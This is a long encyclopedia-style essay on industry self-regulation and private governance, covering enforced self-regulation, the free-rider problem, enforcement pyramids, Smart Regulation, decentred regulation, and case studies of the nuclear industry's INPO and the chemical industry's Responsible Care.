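# Industry self-regulation and private governance in regulatory theory

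## What self-regulation means, and the case made for it by 1997

Industry self-regulation is the making and enforcement of rules by an industry over its own members, usually through a trade association or professional body. Stock exchanges, advertisers and the professions have all regulated themselves. Self-regulation is a regular subject of regulatory studies, the branch of law and social science concerned with who steers the behaviour of firms and people, how, and with what effect. Scholars in the field disagree about whether companies will restrain one another when restraint costs money, and about how much the state must still do if they will. Neil Gunningham, an Australian law professor, and Joseph Rees, who had studied self-regulation in workplace safety and nuclear power, made the case for it in *Industry self-regulation* (1997).

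In the 1980s and 1990s policymakers tended to see two ways of dealing with a polluting or dangerous industry: command and control, meaning legal rules that the state sets and backs with penalties, or leaving firms alone. Both drew criticism. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) cited an estimate that regulating American business cost $4.8 billion in 1979, with nearly $100 billion in compliance costs for industry, and government inspectors still could not check every workplace regularly. In *Decentring Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2001) listed the standard complaints about command and control: the state chose crude instruments, knew too little about the industries it governed, enforced its rules badly, and faced firms with little inclination to comply. She added that command and control was more a caricature than a description of any real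 system. Leaving firms alone also drew criticism where the harm fell on outsiders, since neighbours of a chemical plant can rarely negotiate a private agreement with its owners easily.

Rees wanted a "middle way between government regulation and laissez-faire prescriptions", a phrase the management scholars King and Lenox (2000) adopted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. In the same journal issue as Gunningham and Rees, Sinclair (1997) complained in *Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control?* that the debate had offered only two options, "strict" command and control and "pure" self-regulation, when most workable policies lie between them.

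The middle way appealed largely for practical reasons. Gunningham (1994) reported in *Policing Pollution* that advocates promised speed, flexibility and lower costs, because people who knew the trade would write the standards and look for breaches. Braithwaite reported that in 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, inspected 45 per cent of its members. The next year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. These figures measure the frequency of inspections, not their strictness, but Braithwaite also found that inspections differed in thoroughness. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters usually came twice a year, unannounced, and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a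 year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

Braithwaite took his drug-industry examples from the more reputable companies, and he did not think they settled the matter, because a corporation may be more able than the state to police itself without being more willing to do so. Conservation and consumer groups went further and called self-regulation a sham, with weak standards and mild, secret punishments. Gunningham quoted Braithwaite's later remark that self-regulation is sometimes "a strategy to give the government an excuse for not doing its job".

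### Three arrangements under one name

People disagreed about self-regulation partly because they defined it differently. When Black collected the definitions in use around 2000, she found very little agreement. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defined it as a "process by which an organized group regulates the behaviour of its members". In a Canadian government guide, self-regulation was not voluntary at all, because in Canada the term referred to powers that the state had delegated to the professions. Britain's National Consumer Council required only that industry have some input into the rules, so its definition included a large amount of delegated legislation.

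Most writers use "self-regulation" to mean a collective arrangement in which an association makes rules for its members and has some means of holding them to the rules. A single firm's unilateral promise is usually called voluntarism instead. In the early 1990s, for instance, Monsanto published an annual account of its progress towards environmental targets it had set for itself. No industry body could have held Monsanto to those targets if it had dropped them.

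The term also covers rules inside a firm that the state requires the firm to have. Braithwaite called this enforced self-regulation. The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, a regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. It may not approve rules that fall below the minimum standards in legislation. The company pays for its own inspectors, who must be independent of its managers. Government inspectors mostly check the company's inspectors, looking in particular at how many offenders the company has disciplined. If managers overrule the head of compliance, that person must report it to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaches of the company's own rules are offences under public law.

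Braithwaite wanted different rules for different firms partly to cut red tape and partly because of a formal argument by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a standard gets tighter, the cost of meeting it rises steeply, while the expected cost of ignoring it (the chance of detection times the penalty) stays roughly the same. Past some point, tightening the standard leads so many firms to ignore it that overall performance gets worse. A company with an old plant reaches that point sooner than one about to build, so an agency that can set separate rules can require more of the company that can do more. The scheme needs firms large enough to afford a compliance group, and Braithwaite kept ordinary government inspection for the rest. He called the idea "impractical", in inverted commas, but thought it worth discussing.

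Enforced self-regulation involves the state at every step, while collective self-regulation may involve it heavily or hardly at all. Black distinguished four relationships that an industry group can have with government. She gave no examples, but familiar cases fit these four types.

| Relation | The government's part | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated | Requires or designates a group to make and enforce rules within a framework that the government sets | The American securities dealers' association, inspecting its members for breaches of federal rules |
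| Sanctioned | Approves rules that the group has written | British trade association codes with the approval of the Office of Fair Trading |
| Coerced | Threatens to legislate, and may take a reserve power to do so | Chemical producers adopting a common code under pressure for stricter law |
| Voluntary | None, direct or indirect | A trade body that writes an advertising code with no prompting from ministers |

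Mandated and sanctioned schemes are forms of co-regulation, in which industry rules have some backing in law or the government helps make or enforce them. Some writers also apply the label to coerced schemes, especially where the government holds a backstop power to step in if the industry fails. The line between coerced and voluntary schemes is hard to draw, because an industry that fears legislation may act well before any minister threatens it, and its association will describe the result as voluntary.

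Self-regulation can also involve outsiders other than the state. Black called it "verified" when third parties, such as auditors or campaign groups, monitor members' compliance, and "accredited" when another private body, such as a standards council, vouches for both the rules and compliance with them. She cited the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as an example of verification, although Gunningham had found in 1994 that the Australian version still relied entirely on companies' self-reports. The same scheme can therefore be of different types in different countries or at different times.

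### Free riding

The main theoretical objection to self-regulation applies to the collective kind. Suppose ten firms share a reputation because the public does not tell them apart, so an accident at one damages all. Each firm can spend 4 on safety, which adds 10 to the value of the shared reputation. The ten firms split that gain equally, so each receives 1.

A firm that acts alone pays 4 and gets back 1, so it loses 3. If all ten firms act, each pays 4 and receives 10, so each gains 6, which they would all prefer to nobody acting. But when the other nine act, a firm gains 6 if it joins them and 9 if it holds back. Holding back leaves it 3 better off however many of the others act. This is free riding, which means benefiting from other firms' restraint without paying for one's own. If all ten firms reason this way, none of them acts and none gains anything.

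A penalty can make compliance the better choice for a firm. Holding back is worth 3 to the firm, so any fine above 3 is enough if the association always catches offenders. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to exceed 12. An association with no inspectors therefore needs very heavy penalties, but it may not be free to impose them. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits the punishments that competitors can agree to inflict on one another.

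The number of firms matters too. With only two, each gets back 5 of the 10 that its effort creates, so it gains 1 even if the other does nothing. With three, each gets back about 3.3, less than the 4 it spends, and the temptation to do nothing returns. Firm size has a similar effect. If one giant among the ten takes half of the shared benefit and nine small firms split the rest, the giant gets back 5 for the 4 it spends and will act alone. A small firm would get back less than 0.6, so it will not. The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in 1965 that large groups need sanctions, but that in a small group one or two members may value the common good enough to carry more than their share of the cost. Tests of the theory have produced conflicting results, perhaps because researchers chose different settings.

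Gunningham described the chemical industry in similar terms in 1994. The big transnational companies had famous names to protect and money to invest for the long term. Many small producers had neither, and they often had the oldest plant and the worst pollution. One industry respondent in Australia predicted that once companies realised the programme would cost three billion dollars "they'll drop it like a hot brick". If enough small firms held back, the public would keep blaming the whole industry, and the large firms would lose much of their reason for continuing.

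Gunningham was not sure, however, that free riding was the right diagnosis. He also considered what Maitland had called an assurance problem in 1985, in which firms are willing to do their fair share but hold back because they cannot be confident that others are doing theirs. The ten-firm example shows the difference if each firm also places a value of 4 on doing its part when the rest are doing theirs. If the other nine act, joining them is now worth 10 and holding back is still worth 9, so the firm joins. If nobody else acts, the firm would still lose 3 by going first, so it holds back. Either situation can therefore last, with all the firms acting or none of them. To move from none acting to all acting, firms need reliable information about each other more than they need punishment.

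The distinction makes self-regulation look more promising, but Gunningham still thought there was "overwhelming evidence" that moral pressure alone would fail, because some firms would inevitably defect and each defection would weaken the understanding on which the others' cooperation depended. The Criminology Research Council's summary of *Policing Pollution* describes the classic remedy as mutual coercion, mutually agreed on, because the willing majority may stop complying unless somebody forces the code on the unwilling few.

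### The case that Gunningham and Rees made

Three years later Gunningham and Rees argued that industry self-regulation can work, and work efficiently, in at least some settings. In their view, economists had largely ignored it because they concentrate on individual behaviour and neglect groups, while mainstream regulatory theorists had considered it but discounted it too soon. The ten-firm example illustrates the complaint about economics. Each firm in the example calculates by itself, and its wants stay the same throughout. An association that brings the firms together may change what each one knows about the others, and perhaps also what each one wants.

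Gunningham and Rees examined self-regulation from five perspectives, which they described as closely related but distinct: mediating institutions, industrial morality, how firms institutionalize responsibility, how institutions respond to outside pressure, and what the state and third parties contribute. Gunningham's earlier report and other scholars' work show how each of these operates and where difficulties arise.

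A mediating institution stands between the individual firm and the state. In industry it is usually the trade association, and its simplest tool is the meeting. King and Lenox describe how regular meetings help leading firms identify laggards and negotiate improvements with them. A chief executive whose company compares badly will be embarrassed even in a private meeting. Workshops also spread techniques that save members money, which firms adopt without coercion. All of this depends on firms believing that they share a fate. The head of Du Pont in Australia told an industry conference in 1993 that on safety "we are only as strong as our weakest link". Firms that do not believe this can leave. The Australian association that represented many of the smaller chemical companies withdrew from Responsible Care, citing its cost and the risk of having to disclose commercial secrets.

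Industrial morality is the most ambitious of the five ideas. Black cites Gunningham and Rees for the claim that self-regulation both stimulates and draws on the "internal morality" of a sector. An industry code puts in writing what a responsible firm does, and managers who work with it for long enough may come to regard it as ordinary good practice. In the example, the extra value of 4 might come from this. But a company can also adopt a code symbolically, gain credit with customers and neighbours, and change nothing in its plants. Outsiders can't easily tell it from a company that believes in the code, and Gunningham's doubts about moral pressure apply fully here.

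A firm institutionalizes responsibility when it turns a promise into jobs, budgets and procedures that outlast the executive who made it. Black lists Gunningham and Rees among the writers who showed that regulation depends on firms having both the organisational capacity and the will to comply. Braithwaite had seen such capacity in the drug industry. One quality control director had rejected a batch that was slightly over strength, though government inspectors would probably have missed it, because he wanted employees to see that specifications were not negotiable. Another manager slipped weak samples into the laboratory's work to find out whether his staff were really testing.

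Arrangements like these need people whom production managers cannot quietly overrule, and profit targets make that harder to achieve. Gunningham cites a 1991 survey covering 98 of the largest American corporations doing business overseas, which asked environment directors and chief executives what kept their companies from doing better on health, safety and the environment. The most common answer, given by 53 per cent, was the emphasis on short-term profit. The sample was small and the respondents were judging their own employers, but they had little reason to invent this answer. Braithwaite similarly expected purely voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost the company money, some that cost it nothing, and a few that were profitable only in the short run. He thought companies would commonly ignore recommendations that went further.

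External pressure can give companies a financial reason to act responsibly. An oil company worried about spills can take its name off its tankers or leave the shipping to contractors. According to Gunningham, large chemical companies had no such easy way to avoid blame, because an explosion is visible and the public quickly learns whose plant it was. They concluded that they could not improve their image without improving their conduct. Many small suppliers have no public profile and little to fear from bad publicity, so the pressure is weakest on the firms that, in Gunningham's account, often had the worst problems. The pressure may also fade with time, and companies in financial difficulty tend to cut voluntary spending first.

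Gunningham saw getting firms to cooperate with the chemical industry's scheme and convincing the public that they had as separate problems. Cooperation alone would not convince the public while companies were allowed to "grade their own exam papers". King and Lenox add that a common code can make bad performers harder for outsiders to identify, because firms that would otherwise respond to public pressure in different ways look alike once they have all signed it. Someone outside the industry, either the state or a third party, therefore has to be able to check what each firm is doing, but companies often resisted releasing comparable figures because their lawyers feared liability.

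In 1994 Gunningham proposed a three-sided arrangement in which government and third parties would oversee the chemical industry's own scheme. This is co-regulation by the usual definitions. He thought the industry might be among the "small minority of cases" in which private and public interests were close enough for self-regulation to be viable, but he still did not want the industry to run the scheme alone.

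## Smart Regulation and decentred regulation, 1998 to 2001

In 1994 Gunningham proposed that government and third parties oversee the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme. Four years later, he and the criminologist Peter Grabosky turned the idea into a general approach in *Smart Regulation*, a book on environmental policy. They built on a model of enforcement that John Braithwaite had developed with Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist.

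### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators have long disagreed about whether to persuade firms or punish them. Some firms take advantage of an agency that only persuades, while constant punishment antagonises firms that would have complied anyway. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommended tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates with a firm as long as the firm cooperates, gets tougher when the firm stops, and relents when it improves.

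This requires a range of sanctions. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) lists seven steps, from mildest to most severe: persuasion, a warning letter, an administrative notice, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and revocation of the licence. The steps are usually drawn as a pyramid because regulators should do most of their work at the bottom and very little at the top.

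Ayres and Braithwaite proposed another pyramid for choosing a regulatory system. As the legal scholar Colin Scott explains in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, a government begins by encouraging an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, and then to command and control, first with discretion over punishment and finally without it.

An agency that can impose severe sanctions as a last resort should seldom need to. Suppose a firm saves 3 a year by neglecting safety and holds a licence worth 100. If neglect carries a one-in-twenty chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the firm saves, so it does better to comply. But the threat works only if the firm's managers believe it. If the agency's only power is to close the plant, they know it is unlikely to do so over a late report. This is a good reason to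 have intermediate sanctions, which Braithwaite called crucial in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*.

Scott gives several reasons to doubt that agencies can move up the pyramid step by step. British-style parliaments are reluctant to let agencies impose formal penalties, so an agency may not control the upper steps of its own pyramid. Inspectors also do not always start at the bottom. In a 1999 study of workplace safety, Gunningham and Johnson found that inspectors stayed near the base on routine visits but went almost exclusively to the punitive half after reports of injuries. A threat to replace self-regulation with legislation depends on politicians, who may have other priorities by then. Scott also mentions Japan, where trade associations regulate their industries with little prospect of the state taking over. If they do so effectively, a credible threat from government is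 not always necessary.

### Three faces and five principles

In *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridged version of the 1998 book's concluding chapter, Gunningham and Sinclair gave the enforcement pyramid three faces: one for government, one for industry self-regulation, and one for third parties such as insurers, banks and campaign groups. When the state cannot escalate its response, industry or third parties may be able to. Pressure can build up a single face or pass between them, as when the American nuclear industry's own safety body turned to the federal regulator to deal with a laggard.

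The Forest Stewardship Council, which was still taking shape in 1998, works almost entirely through third parties. It sets standards for sustainable forestry and approves the organisations that certify timber. Its heaviest sanction is a consumer boycott. Governments can help by endorsing the scheme or buying certified timber, but it can run without their support.

Most third parties cannot act at every level of a face of the pyramid. An insurer is useful in the middle, where it can visit a site, send in independent auditors, raise the premium or cancel the policy. But insurers often struggle to learn more than their clients have to disclose, and they may lack the power to make the worst offenders comply. Government therefore has to require disclosure at the bottom and be ready to use the law at the top. Banks lack options in the middle. Before lending, a bank can look closely at a firm's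 environmental record and press for improvements, but afterwards it may have no sanction short of foreclosure.

Gunningham and Sinclair set out five principles for policymakers to work through in order:

1. Prefer combinations of instruments and regulators to any single one.
2. Prefer less interventionist measures.
3. Escalate up the instrument pyramid as far as the policy goal requires.
4. Empower whoever is best placed to act as a substitute regulator.
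5. Maximise the opportunities for firms to gain from better environmental performance.

The preference for combinations does not extend to using every available measure, a mistake Gunningham and Sinclair called "smorgasbordism". They pointed out that firms can cope with only so many requirements and governments can pay for only so many. The preference for light measures applies only to measures that work. With a highly toxic substance, for example, the right choice may be a simple ban.

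They illustrated the fourth principle with Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers. An international treaty required states to penalise intentional oil spills at sea, but the penalties had almost no effect, partly because nobody could monitor the ships well. A later regime required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, a rule that private parties could easily enforce. Shipowners depended on builders, insurers and the classification societies that inspect and grade ships, and none of these had any interest in helping owners avoid the rule. The regime was extremely successful even though the new equipment cost more.

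Self-regulation is attractive under these principles because it is usually cheap and involves little intrusion or coercion. Gunningham and Sinclair nevertheless considered it unreliable on its own. They divided intervention into prescription (how closely outsiders determine what a firm must do) and coercion (how much pressure they put on it to comply). An industry code may prescribe a good deal, but it has little outside enforcement, so its success depends heavily on how far the industry's interests differ from the public's.

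Firms may not act even where the interests coincide. Gunningham and Sinclair noted that most firms had ignored profitable ways of saving energy unless energy was a large part of their costs, because managers concentrated on the core business. For the chemical industry, they proposed keeping Responsible Care but attaching conditions. Government would intervene more directly if the scheme failed to achieve set outcomes within a given period. Government might also add outside audits and require companies to publish their results, so that investors, customers and campaigners could put pressure on the worst performers.

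### Deciding in advance what happens if self-regulation fails

A measure that looks adequate beforehand may fail in practice. Gunningham and Sinclair recommended that governments announce a tougher replacement at the start and use it only if the first measure fails, an approach they called instrument sequencing. They thought that the less discretion a government keeps over the switch, the stronger the message to industry and the less likely lobbying is to succeed. They compared three schemes as they stood in 1998.

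The United States government had made voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gas emissions under its Climate Action Plan. If companies broke their promises, the government was supposed to legislate targets, but this threat was only implicit. Nobody had defined the targets, and a new administration could drop the idea.

New Zealand had similar agreements but a clearer threat. The government would introduce a carbon tax if industry missed specified reduction targets, although this commitment still depended on which government was in power.

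Australia went furthest, in a scheme to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The industry regulated itself, but under existing legislation a system of tradeable quotas would take effect automatically if the industry missed its targets. A later government could amend the law, but doing so would probably damage it considerably in political terms.

Gunningham and Sinclair ranked these schemes by their design. Their ranking is based on an argument about incentives, since they offered no evidence that Australian firms had tried harder than American ones.

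Sequencing also needs a trigger, an event or measurement that alerts the authorities when the lighter measure has failed. An industry association might ask the government to step in, or a campaign group might expose a serious breach. The government and the industry might also agree on a benchmark, so that tougher rules follow automatically if firms miss it. Gunningham and Sinclair preferred several triggers, and suggested random government inspections, independent auditors, whistle-blowers inside firms, community oversight and compulsory reporting. Having several triggers matters most for schemes that rely on companies' own reports, as Responsible Care in Australia did in 1994.

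The trigger also has to activate early enough. Gunningham and Sinclair called the distance between the trigger and the harm a buffer zone. For instance, if a treaty allowed a country to use 100 tonnes of a chemical and quotas began when use reached 70, the government would have a 30-tonne margin while the new system took effect. Australia set its HCFC trigger well below the level that its international commitments required. The buffer should be larger when it is more important to avoid failure.

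### Good and bad combinations

Voluntarism can work well alongside command and control. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, companies volunteered to cut their releases of toxic chemicals below the existing legal limits, which stayed in force for all firms. Without those limits, other firms could have increased their releases and free-ridden on the volunteers. The combination works because the two instruments set different levels of performance. Gunningham and Sinclair thought that if both had set the same level, one would at best have duplicated the other.

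Command and control combines badly with most economic instruments, such as pollution taxes and tradeable permits. Suppose two factories must cut pollution by ten tonnes between them, and each tonne costs the first factory 10 and the second 50. If they can trade permits, the first factory makes the whole cut for 100 and sells its spare permits to the second. If the government also orders each factory to cut five tonnes, the factories can no longer shift the cuts to where they cost least, and the same ten tonnes cost 300. Gunningham and Sinclair allowed an exception for local pollution, such as farm chemicals running into a river, because cutting pollution more cheaply elsewhere doesn't help the people and wildlife nearby.

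### When not to escalate gradually

Gunningham and Sinclair rejected gradual escalation in two situations, even where a regulator can carry it out. One is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic harm. By the time the regulator finds out how much pressure a firm needs, a species may be extinct or a nuclear plant may have exploded. They suggested using several instruments at once instead, with legal regulation as a safety net. This is an exception to their general preference for light measures, but self-regulation can still be one of the instruments as long as safety does not depend on it alone.

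Nuclear power is both their main example of escalation and an example of where escalation is too risky. These uses are compatible if federal safety law applies throughout and the industry's body works in addition to it. The industry then escalates its efforts to improve a plant while basic legal requirements are already in force, rather than being imposed only after self-regulation fails.

In their 2017 restatement, Gunningham and Sinclair described this exception as a serious risk of "imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage". The 1998 wording did not include "imminent", so it better fits a grave danger that may take decades to appear.

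The other exception is when regulators and firms rarely meet, because tit-for-tat works only with repeated encounters. An inspector who visits a small employer once in many years cannot start with friendly advice and return with a penalty, so a tougher first response may be justified, particularly if the risk is high.

### Black's decentred regulation

*Smart Regulation* still requires somebody, normally the government, to design the mix, watch the triggers and fill the gaps in the pyramid. Julia Black's work gives reasons to doubt that anybody can know enough to do this well. In 2001 Black combined ideas from many writers into what she called a decentred understanding of regulation, though she doubted that any one of them held all of these ideas.

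Black argued that nobody, including industry, has all the knowledge needed to solve a complex social problem, or the overview needed to use every instrument effectively. Such problems have many interacting causes, some of them unknown, and the causes change over time. The more familiar complaint is only that industry knows more about itself than government does. Some of the theorists Black drew on went further and argued that each part of society understands the others only in its own terms. In Scott's example, a legislature may attach criminal penalties to a safety rule to change how firms behave. The courts will treat the rule as criminal law, with the usual protections for defendants, such as proof of intent and of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even if this frustrates the legislature's purpose.

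Power, like knowledge, is scattered. Associations, professions and large firms all regulate people, often without the state's involvement or approval. Regulated people and firms also have some autonomy, in that they keep developing in their own ways whether or not anyone intervenes. A regulator therefore cannot treat their behaviour as fixed, and its own conduct may make them more or less willing to comply. Government and industry also depend on each other to solve their problems. Black argued that, with so many mixed bodies and networks involved, the distinction between public and private no longer explains much about who regulates.

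Advocates of the decentred view also recommend strategies that mix public and private bodies, use several methods, and work indirectly. For example, the law might specify how a company makes decisions about risk without dictating the result. Andrew Dunsire suggested that governments could look for existing conflicts and support the weaker side, for instance by giving consumers better information. He called this technique collibration. Another strategy is to have two bodies do the same job in case one fails.

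Much of Black's account of decentred regulation resembles *Smart Regulation*, which she cited on the need to mix instruments. But she noted that the book approaches regulation from the regulator's position and examines which tools the regulator could use. In a fully decentred view, the regulator is one participant among many, and its plans will interact with those of the others. The difference matters most for sequencing instruments, which assumes that someone can recognise failure and respond in time.

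Black thought the state still mattered. Only states may legitimately use force and make binding law, and voters expect governments to solve collective problems. She wrote that "hierarchy will always lurk behind heterarchy", an arrangement in which no party clearly ranks above the others. An industry negotiating with a government therefore knows that the government could still legislate.

### Who is the "self" in self-regulation?

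Black warned that self-regulation may only move command and control somewhere else, even though it seems to suit a decentred world because the people with the knowledge make the rules. An association that writes rules and punishes breaches needs to know what its members are doing and have the capacity and will to act. Critics say government regulators lack the same knowledge, capacity and will.

A trade association has many members, and a company has many departments with different aims, so self-regulation takes more than willpower. The word "self" is misleading because it implies that the regulator and the regulated are the same person. Black gave the example of a dealer in an investment bank. The bank may have adopted its rules voluntarily, but the dealer experiences them as the demands of compliance officers, risk managers and internal auditors. The dealer can resent, misunderstand or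 get round these rules, just as a company can with government rules.

Black warned of this danger but did not measure how often it occurs. Her warning still qualifies Gunningham and Rees's argument, because an association cannot build a shared sense of responsibility merely by issuing a code. It also helps explain why Braithwaite wanted a company's inspectors to be independent of its managers. Whether self-regulation works depends on relations within the association and within each firm, and a scheme's formal rules may reveal little about either.

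### Regulation without the state, and who answers for it

Black proposed a definition of regulation that does not require the state to be involved. It is a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", guided by a set standard or purpose and aimed at a result that may be stated only broadly. A trade association enforcing a code is regulating by this definition, and so is a campaign group that monitors loggers over several years. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black, 2002) added that the attempt may involve setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. A scheme that fails is still regulation, though ineffective.

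Black included intention in her definition of regulation to address an objection to the decentred approach. If regulation means anything that influences behaviour, then markets, customs, buildings and software all regulate, and nearly every question in social science becomes a question about regulation. She called this "academic colonisation by re-branding". Her definition excludes markets and culture because they have no intentions, although a regulator may use them.

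The definition remains very broad. A parent who enforces bedtime over several years meets it, because they are making a sustained and focused attempt to alter someone's behaviour according to a standard. In 2021 Black used a somewhat narrower version, in which regulators pursue a "collective purpose". This helps to exclude an advertiser who only wants to sell more soap, though families and clubs may still qualify.

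Intention matters for accountability too. An association can give reasons for its decisions and change them, but it makes no sense to demand this of a culture or a market. Black observed in 2001 that legal doctrine had not adapted to regulation by non-government bodies, which could do the same regulatory work as government yet fall outside public law because the courts did not class them as public. Some scholars replied that private law contains many of the same values. In 2002 Black also warned that calling a body a regulator does not prove that it owes the public everything a government owes, and that this must be argued separately. She considered which values should bind such bodies, and how, to be among the most troubling and least developed parts of the decentred approach.

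Nearly twenty years later, Black (2021) returned to the problem in *Constitutionalising Regulatory Governance Systems*. She argued that asking who calls regulators to account is too narrow, because accountability often comes after the event. The larger question is "who regulates the regulators", which includes who sets their goals, what knowledge they rely on, which methods they may use and how they earn trust. She wrote mainly about bodies to which the state has given power, but she extended the question to self-regulatory systems that industries and professions set up within a state. She also argued that state regulation, like private regulation, divides power among many bodies. Making an industry scheme official therefore does not by itself settle who is responsible when it fails.

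## Tests in the nuclear and chemical industries, 1979 to 2013

Much of the argument about whether self-regulation works rests on two American schemes. Nuclear power companies set up a safety body in 1979 that closely inspects its members' plants. Chemical companies adopted a common code about ten years later and let each firm judge its own progress. Both industries acted after a disaster at one company had damaged the reputation of the rest. Studies of the two schemes have reached different results, but they have also used different methods. Researchers have mainly described how the nuclear scheme operates, while they have studied the chemical scheme mainly through statistics.

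### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended stricter federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces the legal minimum, and INPO asks its members to exceed it. Most of INPO's board members are chief executives of the companies it inspects.

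The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, when it was considering what oil companies could learn from them. By then 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site and another week or two on the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the plant's own staff. The inspectors watched how crews worked, including in simulator exercises, and avoided checklists, which they thought encouraged box-ticking.

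INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4. A 5 triggered a shutdown, and INPO had given none since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed all the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies might then lend the poor performer staff to help it improve.

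Sites with good INPO grades also pay lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the companies own and use to insure their plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere. None had ever left, but the National Commission expected that the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

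These pressures could still fail. In December 1984 INPO inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO helped get the company's leaders fired only in 1988, after the plant had shut down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice gone further and shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC. Each time the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

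Such referrals were exceptional. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. NRC staff could not name a time when the agency had used an INPO evaluation in its oversight. The government's pressure on a poor performer therefore came mostly from the NRC's own inspections and its power over licences. But in 1982 the NRC cut one special type of inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work more comprehensively.

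INPO keeps its reports confidential. GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC had decided against issuing a safety notice because INPO had already warned the companies. The NRC publishes its notices, so the public did not receive these warnings. INPO officials argued that publishing their reports would make plant staff less candid and companies more defensive. In *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* (1993), the Los Angeles Times reported that a watchdog group had compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones and listed problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed. INPO's officials may have been right about candour, but confidentiality left outsiders with little means of checking the scheme's success.

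### What a single case can show

Rees gave the first detailed account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a surprising success. King and Lenox report his view that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and quote him calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", always available to deal with a company that defied its peers.

A case study like this can trace a problem from the inspection report to the boardroom and show which pressures changed a company's conduct, but it cannot show how safe the plants would have been without INPO. Serious events at American reactors became much rarer between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, though in those years the NRC also changed its inspections and operators gained experience. Rees also could not compare members with non-members, because every nuclear utility belonged. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation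 Reduce Pollution?* that this is typical of concentrated industries, where almost all firms join a scheme at the same time. Rees's account is therefore good evidence that competent self-regulation is possible, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

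Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution and the safe use of products. They specified which practices a company should have in place but let it set its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

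Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that campaigners telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Of these facilities, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but these were not audits. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were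 willing and able to give the information.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test two rival predictions. Members should have cut their pollution faster than non-members if meetings, shared norms and the exchange of techniques were enough to change behaviour, but more slowly if companies exploited the lack of sanctions.

Companies could exploit the scheme in several ways. Adverse selection occurs when bad performers are especially keen to join because membership helps disguise them. Moral hazard occurs when a firm makes less effort after joining because the association cannot observe or punish this. Symbolic adoption occurs when a firm signs a code but changes nothing, whether out of deceit or naivety.

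American factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its pollution was above or below that level.

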